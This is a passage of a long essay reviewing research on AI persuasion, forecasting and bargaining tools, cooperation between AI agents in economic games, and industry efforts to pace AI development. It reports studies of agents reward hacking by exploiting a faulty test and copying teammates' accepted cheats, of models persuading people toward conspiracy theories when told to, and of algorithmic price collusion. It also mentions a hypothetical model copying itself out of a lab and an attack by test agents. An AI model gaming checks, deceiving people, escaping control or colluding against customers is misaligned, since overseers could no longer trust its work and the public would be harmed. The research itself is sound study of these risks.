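In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to talk them out of the belief by responding to that evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and a control group chatted with it about something else.

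*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI models persuasive. The study had 19 models argue for assigned positions on British political issues, varied the models' size, training and instructions, and checked 466,769 of their factual claims.

| | Costello and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 2,190 American believers in a conspiracy theory | 76,977 British adults |
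| **The AI's task** | Argue against the participant's theory | Argue for an assigned view on one of 707 issues |
| **Average length** | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| **Change compared with control, on a 100-point scale** | 16.8 points in the first study, 12.3 in the second | 9.4 points on average, an estimated 15.9 in the most persuasive set-up |
| **What lasted** | Nearly all of it after two months | About 40% after one month |
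| **Accurate claims** | 99.2% | 81% overall, about 70% in the most persuasive set-up |

The accuracy figure for the first study comes from a professional fact-checker, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The columns are not directly comparable, because the two teams asked different questions and checked facts in different ways. The evidence also favored the AI's position in the first study, because most of the theories were false. On a disputed political question, a model may keep producing arguments after it has run out of good evidence.

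In Hackenburg's experiments, using personal information added less than one point to the models' persuasiveness, though many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its message to each person's psychology. Extra training mattered much more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The team also tested eight persuasion strategies by putting them in the models' instructions. The most effective was to pack the argument with facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive.

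The same strategy also hurt accuracy. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The strategy therefore produced at least twice as many true claims, but more than four times as many false ones. Checking 25 claims at five minutes each would take over two hours, but the conversation lasted about nine minutes.

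When the team told a model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more convincing, so falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. A developer who insists on accuracy may therefore lose little persuasive power. Problems arise when a developer rewards only persuasion, as a campaign or an advertiser might.

Some of the persuasive models work much like the Habermas Machine. To make them more persuasive, Hackenburg's team had them draft 12 or more replies at each turn, used a second model to predict which would shift the listener's opinion most, and sent that one. The Habermas Machine also drafts many texts and uses a second model to predict how people will react, but it looks for a text that a whole group will accept rather than one that will move a single person to a position someone else has chosen. Because the methods are so similar, an engineer who can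 build one system already knows most of what is needed to build the other.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (January 2026) shows how easily AI persuasion can be used to mislead. Models told to mislead people increased belief in conspiracy theories. An immediate correction left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, though outside an experiment there is no guarantee that people will receive one. Debunking was more likely than deception to change beliefs by a very large amount, and at least one model usually refused to deceive.

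Schmachtenberger's plan depends on these tools helping cooperation more than manipulation. Honest persuaders seem to have some advantage over dishonest ones when both are present. But a small model that anyone can download became roughly as persuasive as GPT-4o after the extra selection step, so rules for the biggest companies would not reach every manipulator. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look riskier but does not refute it, because they were predicting whether AI could get people to act against their own interests.

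The biggest uncertainty is whether people will have these conversations by choice. Researchers paid the participants to start one, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes debating policy with a machine.

### Tools for forecasting, bargaining and checking

Forethought, the research organisation behind the study of AI-enabled coups, also published *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). In it, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up the development of AI tools that help people foresee dangers, negotiate, and check that others are keeping an agreement. They argue that developers can partly choose the order in which AI abilities arrive, because they decide what data to collect and how to use computing power. The essay does not test these tools, but other researchers have tried versions of all three.

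Forecasting has had the most direct tests. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 12 language models on 31 questions about future events, and the averages were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 human forecasters. In another experiment, people with an AI assistant made noticeably better forecasts, even when the assistant had been told to be overconfident. Today's models are much stronger. Better forecasts would help governments that are unsure whether a danger is real. They would do less for the two companies in the trap, which already know that both will end up worse off. In Bostrom's model of an AI race, better information about rivals can even raise the danger.

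The Habermas Machine is a working prototype for one part of negotiation, finding words that everyone can accept. Other teams have let AI agents bargain with one another. Forethought hopes such tools will find deals that busy or suspicious people miss. Suppose a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $80. An AI that receives both figures in confidence can work out that a deal is possible. But if the seller expects this and says $85, hoping for a higher price, the AI will report that there is no deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile bargain between two such parties if each can lie about its limit, each can walk away, and nobody subsidises them. A more capable mediator faces the same problem unless it can find out whether people are telling the truth.

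Verification is the most valuable of the three for escaping a trap. In the two-company example, the penalty worked only if the authority caught more than half of those who rushed. If AI raised the share caught from 40% to 60%, both companies would switch from rushing to being careful.

Parts of this already exist. Global Fishing Watch finds unreported fishing vessels in satellite images. In 2016, researchers at Princeton and its plasma physics laboratory demonstrated a method, intended for nuclear warheads, that lets an inspector confirm that two objects match without learning how either is made. The method doesn't need AI. Forethought also discusses automatic enforcement of treaties between states, but this remains an idea. Someone would have to decide what the system may inspect and what happens when it reports a violation.

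### From volunteers to rivals

If both companies in the trap used Polis, they would probably both vote for the statement "We should both be careful", because each gets 3 points when both are careful and 1 when both rush. The statement would get the highest possible score, but both companies would still rush afterwards.

Participants in the British experiments did not have to pay a tax, close a factory or disarm because of what their group endorsed, so the experiments did not test whether agreement would hold when it had such consequences. People with something to lose might also learn to manipulate the process. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight after they had criticised the first draft, so a professional negotiator would have good reason to object to every first draft. Tessler and colleagues say that participants need to contribute in good faith, which is hard to expect of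 rivals.

Agreement can still be enough where each side would keep its word if it expected the other to. Agreement among citizens can also give a government the confidence to pass a law that binds every competitor, which is closer to what happened with Uber. The voters worked out what they wanted within weeks, but the state spent four years making the company comply.

A third attractor would need similar agreements between states, without a world ruler to enforce them. Taiwan could threaten Uber with a T$25 million fine, but if two governments promise to slow an arms race, no higher authority can fine either of them for breaking the promise. Each will therefore want to see what the other is doing and know how it can respond if the other cheats.

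## 2024 to 2026: Experiments on whether AI agents cooperate

People already let AI agents shop, negotiate and write software for them. If agents could make and keep agreements for their owners, they might free people from multipolar traps. But an agent that faithfully pursues its owner's interests could fall into the same traps, much faster than a person would.

### Bargaining with the neighbours

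The hopeful theory comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In 1960 he argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would settle externalities among themselves. Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of harm and a filter costs $300. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter because compensating them would cost more. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it, say, $400 to fit one, which leaves each side $100 better off. The factory fits the filter in either case, for a net gain of $200. But finding all the neighbours, agreeing on a price and checking the filter could easily cost more than $200, in which case a deal wouldn't be worth making.

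Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI agents could make the costs of bargaining almost disappear. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines a street where a child has asthma. A delivery lorry's agent sees that there is a "clean air fee" for driving down the street, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents waive the fee. The agents of 10,000 residents could also band together instantly and quote a single price to a factory that wants to pollute more.

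Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the cost of doing business dramatically. They think the results will depend partly on whether agents can work across rival platforms. An agent tied to one shop, for example, may not look hard for a better price elsewhere. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has taken up the idea too. Its programme thesis (Obadia, 2026) describes a future in which agents negotiate for people and verify that others keep their side of a deal.

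Deals are harder to reach in large groups, even when AI agents negotiate them. Krier gives the example of a developer who has to compensate every homeowner near an ugly new building. Each owner would privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and all would be paid the same amount, to stop anyone from holding out for more. Suppose 99 owners would accept $1,000 and one wants $5,000. Splitting the $104,000 total equally would give each owner $1,040, which the last one would refuse. Paying everyone $5,000 would satisfy them all but raise the bill to $500,000. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent and only they know their true minimum, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows.

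Krier suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so that exaggeration costs them money. This would help, but it would also tax an owner who really does value the view that much. Krier admits that bargaining has other limits. It doesn't decide who has the right to clean air in the first place, and a poor farmer might sell that right cheaply because he needs cash. Someone who wants to release a deadly virus won't bargain, and courts have to enforce the contracts. The theory is therefore much more useful for disputes between neighbours than for arms races between governments.

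### Promises that others can check

Allan Dafoe and colleagues started much of the research on this problem with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They proposed that researchers build AI that is good at understanding others, communicating, creating institutions and making believable commitments, which matter most where no court can enforce a promise.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how software might make one. Suppose the two AI companies from the first example each hand their decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Company A submits a program that chooses to be careful if the other program is identical to it, and chooses to rush otherwise. If B submits the same program, both companies are careful and get 3. If B submits anything else, A rushes, and B can get at most 1. B therefore does best by copying A's program,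 even with no authority to punish it.

This offers a way out of the trap, but a pair of programs that always rush is also stable, so the companies still have to coordinate on the better pair. Each company must also know that the program it read is the one running, and that the other company's managers can't override it. Modern AI makes this harder, because nobody can reliably tell what a language model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

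Researchers have tried a rougher substitute: telling a model how similar its counterpart is. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that this can induce cooperation, but that cooperation was hardest to achieve in games with several players. In one set of those games, the Claude model stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%.

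### Why nobody gives

Most of those models failed at the public goods game. In a typical version, four players hold 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all four give everything, the pool grows from 80 tokens to 128, and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps everything while the others give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others get 24. If nobody gives, each keeps 20.

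| Other players who give everything | Your total if you give everything | Your total if you keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

A player who keeps everything always ends up 12 tokens better off. Each token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the four players. The giver gets back only 0.4, so the group gains while the giver loses.

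In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models or settings on a version of this game, running 100 trials of each. Each player in a group of four could keep 100 points or give them to a pool, which the organiser doubled. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Developer and models | Gave without extended reasoning | Gave with extended reasoning |
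|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two settings | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o also became less generous when the researchers made it reason first. With 15 steps of reasoning, it gave in only 33% of trials.

They then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's gifts. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less, and all-GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much as all-o1 groups. An owner choosing an agent for a mixed group would prefer o1, but if every owner chose it, they would all be worse off.

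*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o gave 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. The models preferred to enforce giving through rewards, whereas people had mostly used punishment.

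One of the study's results is evidence against its title, which blames reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Claude's 93% in the other study also shows that a model can reason at length and still give.

It is also unclear whether o1 made a mistake. In a game played once, keeping the points is correct for a player who cares only about their own score, and Li and Shirado's instructions did not specify what goal the model should pursue. It may have treated the question as an economics exercise. The behaviour is still worrying for anyone who plans to let such a model make real decisions, but this explanation suggests that developers can change it by training models to pursue different goals.

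### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which even a selfish agent can benefit from restraint. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

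The agents can catch 10 tons each month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left will double back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake falls to 40 tons and recovers only to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents can take everything that is left, which destroys the fishery.

The team tested 15 models on this lake and on two similar problems involving a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same helped them sustain the resource for longer. When the team added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%. Each condition had only 15 runs, so this was a fall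 from eight successes to five, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

More capable models did better in GovSim, whereas reasoning models often did worse in the public goods game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents have compatible goals but fail to achieve them together, from conflict, in which their goals clash. This distinction helps explain the results. Many of the fishing agents in GovSim failed because they didn't foresee how their catches would affect the lake, so better foresight helped them. In a one-round public goods game, thinking further ahead only makes it clearer to a player that it would earn more by not contributing.

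*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a newer case of miscoordination. Four agents shared an energy reserve that refilled if they used it moderately, but heavy use would reduce their later supply. Fishing also involves some conflict, since each agent has an incentive to take more while the others hold back.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the fishers make laws, much as Ostrom's communities did. Agents wrote laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them. Each agent also needed 7 units of fish a month to survive. Rehm used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws got through 12 months with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. The difference is promising, but Rehm could not rule out chance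 after allowing for the number of comparisons made.

When the lake could sustainably supply only 28 units a month, enough for four agents, almost every group failed with or without laws. The agents often proposed removing a member but voted the proposals down. In a separate test, voters approved a removal law 8% of the time when they saw who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the law postponed the removal until a future crisis. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, usually without anyone being removed. So self-government may help agents share a surplus, but when resources are scarce, a reserve seems to help more than laws do.

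### Do newer models cooperate?

The experiments that linked reasoning to selfishness used models that are now long out of date. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the closest thing to a broad retest, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, so the link between reasoning and selfishness does not seem to hold generally. Cooperation fell across several generations of small OpenAI models and rose across Google's.

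The two extremes are not directly comparable because GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. The results from the tenth and final round, when players can no longer retaliate, are more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, so testing it for only nine rounds would have been a very poor guide to what it did in the tenth.

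*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded strongly to how their partners played. On average, they cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones, so they did not free-ride whenever they could.

But AI agents can also cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game in which six players start with 40 units each and must together put 120 into a pool. If they fall short, a catastrophe may destroy whatever they have left. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 36 when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. A group should therefore contribute when the risk is above 50%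 and keep its units when the risk is below that.

Four of the five models gave roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and contributing had no benefit. When the instructions said that only the model's own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk under those instructions. Groups of identical agents may avoid a catastrophe because they tend to split a target evenly, but this tendency would also let a less generous rival exploit them.

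Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. In a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over, and the group failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Cooperators can therefore do well under competition if they often land in groups that succeed, even though they earn less than any free-rider in the same group.

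No published test using these games appears to include the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Cooperation has changed so much between versions that these models may not behave like earlier ones.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn from one another to "reward hack", which means to pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

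When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

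Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. Warnings worked much better if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record did not say whether the code was accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, where the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

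Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while warnings kept it to 12%. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

A similar spread has occurred outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation cautions that the suggestions may not have caused the cheating, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

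In Vaid's experiments, no agent lost anything when a teammate cheated, and none had to cheat to keep up. So the agents were not in a multipolar trap, even though cheating spread among them much as it does in a race. This matters for the metacrisis argument because someone who saw only the spread might blame rivalry and try to reform the whole system. Vaid suggests a much simpler change, labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

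### From games to working agents

A model playing a game has no real money at stake, and it may recognise the public goods game from textbooks. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents will cooperate. They are better evidence of how rules affect cooperation, because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. Vaid's evidence about acceptance labels is strong for this reason, at least for the model and task tested. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) connects behaviour in games with how well teams of agents do scientific work, which suggests the games measure something useful.

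The biggest difference is that a deployed agent works for somebody. A fishing company that wants larger catches can tell its agent to pursue them, or replace one that holds back too much. Making agents more generous will not free the company from its trap if the company can switch to a greedier one. But if the law limits its catch, an agent can help the company plan within that limit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company whose agents share a daily pool of credits for using outside software. Each agent uses too many because it is trying to do its own job well. The company can easily fix this by giving each agent a quota. But when agents from rival companies share a resource, no one is in charge of all of them, so their owners would have to agree on quotas and on penalties for breaking them.

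That agreement is more urgent when agents act quickly. The fishers who took 12 tons each had until the third month to notice their mistake. If software agents drew on a shared resource once a minute, they could exhaust it in three minutes. They could also renegotiate in seconds, but only if their owners had already given them permission and a way to enforce the new agreement.

### When cooperation hurts people

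Sometimes people are better off when agents fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion." Suppose the two companies sell the same product, and "careful" means charging a high price while "rushing" means undercutting the other. The payoffs can be the same as before, with 3 each if both charge high prices and 1 each if both undercut. But now customers pay more if the companies escape the trap by cooperating.

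Ordinary software has already learned to cooperate in setting prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. If one cut its price, the other did too for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

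The habits that make an agent a good partner also make it good at collusion. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had not. This strategy can help protect a fishery or maintain a cartel. The games test only how a model treats the other players, so they don't show how it would treat customers outside the game.

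Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that agents skilled at cooperating may harm people outside their group, and that skills such as understanding others can also help an agent deceive or threaten them. The tools that could help Krier's coalition of residents bargain with a factory could also help a coalition of landlords raise rents.

Tennenholtz's programs would also work for a cartel. Two sellers could each submit a program that charges a high price only if the other program is identical. Competition authorities could read and ban those programs, which may be easier than proving what two executives said in private. Calvano's algorithms would be harder to deal with because they contain no agreement that authorities could read.

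## 2023 to 2026: Attempts to restrain the AI race

The leaders of the largest AI companies have warned for years that AI could end in catastrophe, but they have kept racing to build it. Some AI companies now say the public needs them to make a pact with their rivals, although competition law exists to stop rivals from making pacts at their customers' expense. This is the hardest real-world test of the metacrisis argument so far, because the competitors are few, know one another and say they fear the outcome, so ignorance could not explain a failure to slow down.

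### How a race makes careful teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race with a single choice for each team. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses how much safety to keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

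In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one of the cases they plot, there are two teams and an enmity of 1. Suppose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both teams start at total safety, a team that gives up 0.01 of it raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. It also adds one point of disaster risk, but only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses half a point and comes out ahead. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning is worth less when the AI is likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5 the gain equals the loss, so both teams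 stop there, with a 50% risk of disaster.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it suffers from its own carelessness less often but gains just as much from each cut in safety. The teams stop cutting when safety falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. If all teams can see each other's capabilities, a team that leads by only 0.1 must keep its safety level at or below 0.1 to stay ahead, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. Teams that don't know the race is close have no reason to lower their safety in this way. The table applies the model's formulas to the same range of capabilities.

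| Enmity | What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that situation, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

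The percentages come from a simplified model with one race, one winner and no negotiation, in which safety precautions always slow a team down, so they are not forecasts for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger, including building trust, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the dangerous outcome together. Their result about knowledge is relevant to any such agreement. Inspectors who check that rivals are being careful may also reveal how far ahead each one is, so it would be safer for them to report on precautions but not on progress.

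### The pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, and Elon Musk.

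No major lab announced such a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk had registered a new AI company that same month and announced it in July. This looks hypocritical, but a competitor who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might do the same to avoid being the only one who stopped.

The efforts that followed mostly expressed agreement about the danger. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but neither text required anyone to develop AI more slowly.

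In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His point is reasonable for laboratory work, but governments could have used six months to write rules without having a dangerous model to study.

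### Promises with an escape clause

Companies wrote rules for themselves instead of pausing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has one of these abilities, the company commits to strengthening its safeguards or holding the model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks. California has required the largest developers to publish them since January 2026.

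Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety frameworks cover how each company should prevent an accident, but not how the companies should respond together after one. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but then fail to improve itself. Other labs may have similar models, and cloud companies may be running the copies without knowing it. The companies have no shared terms for such an event, no agreed order in which to alert one another, and no way of knowing how the others will respond.

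The gap persists because preparation protects everyone, but the company that prepares has to pay for it. A company that keeps its plans vague also has more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. In addition, AI companies don't know at what point AI becomes dangerous. Mengesha points to experiments with a similar uncertainty, in which people had to pay into a pool to avert a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, they stopped contributing, even though they would have preferred to cooperate.

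The frameworks also have an escape clause. Mengesha notes that under a proposal from Anthropic, a developer can lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in April 2025. The reasoning is sensible, because one company's safeguards do little good if another has the same capability without them. But the rule makes each company's promise only as strong as that of the least careful company, because once one goes ahead without safeguards, the others may follow. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others.

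Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specific emergencies, written as "if this happens, we will do that". They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The bond would have to be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise, so it would have to be very large if the gain were the lead in AI. Mengesha accepts that some companies might file plans they never meant to carry out, but thinks it is better to set up an imperfect system soon than to wait for a perfect one that arrives too late.

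### "Pacing the frontier"

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

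His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman made the same commitment within a day and wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk posted, "Dario is right." The quick response is a change from 2023. But admitting inspectors is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, and Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

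On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to pace progress as a whole. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Parekh, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed the first big stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

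Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but would accept 60 days if every company had to comply. That difference is some of the best evidence for the competitive trap, because a company that waited 60 days alone would quickly fall behind. A company that needs 30 days to turn one model into a better one gets through 12 rounds a year without any wait. Adding 14 days to each round cuts that to about eight, and adding 60 days cuts it to four. If each round took 180 days instead, a 14-day wait would hardly matter. The rule therefore works as a speed limit should, restraining a company most when self-improvement is fastest.

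Amodei also believes that good behaviour can spread through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become interested in the practice too. In the two-company example, this would make careless companies less attractive to staff and customers, so they would gain less by rushing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He thinks the standard at Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate.

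### When slowing down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, so AI companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but as an article in Lawfare explains, they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including some agreements to limit output. A pause that works has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but those details make it look like an agreement about when to bring products to market.

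Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust prosecution might deter companies from useful cooperation, such as testing one another's models. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Constantin points out that the EU cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

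Within about a week of Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI down and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if the plaintiffs lose, AI companies now face a legal risk when they publicly agree with a rival that AI is dangerous.

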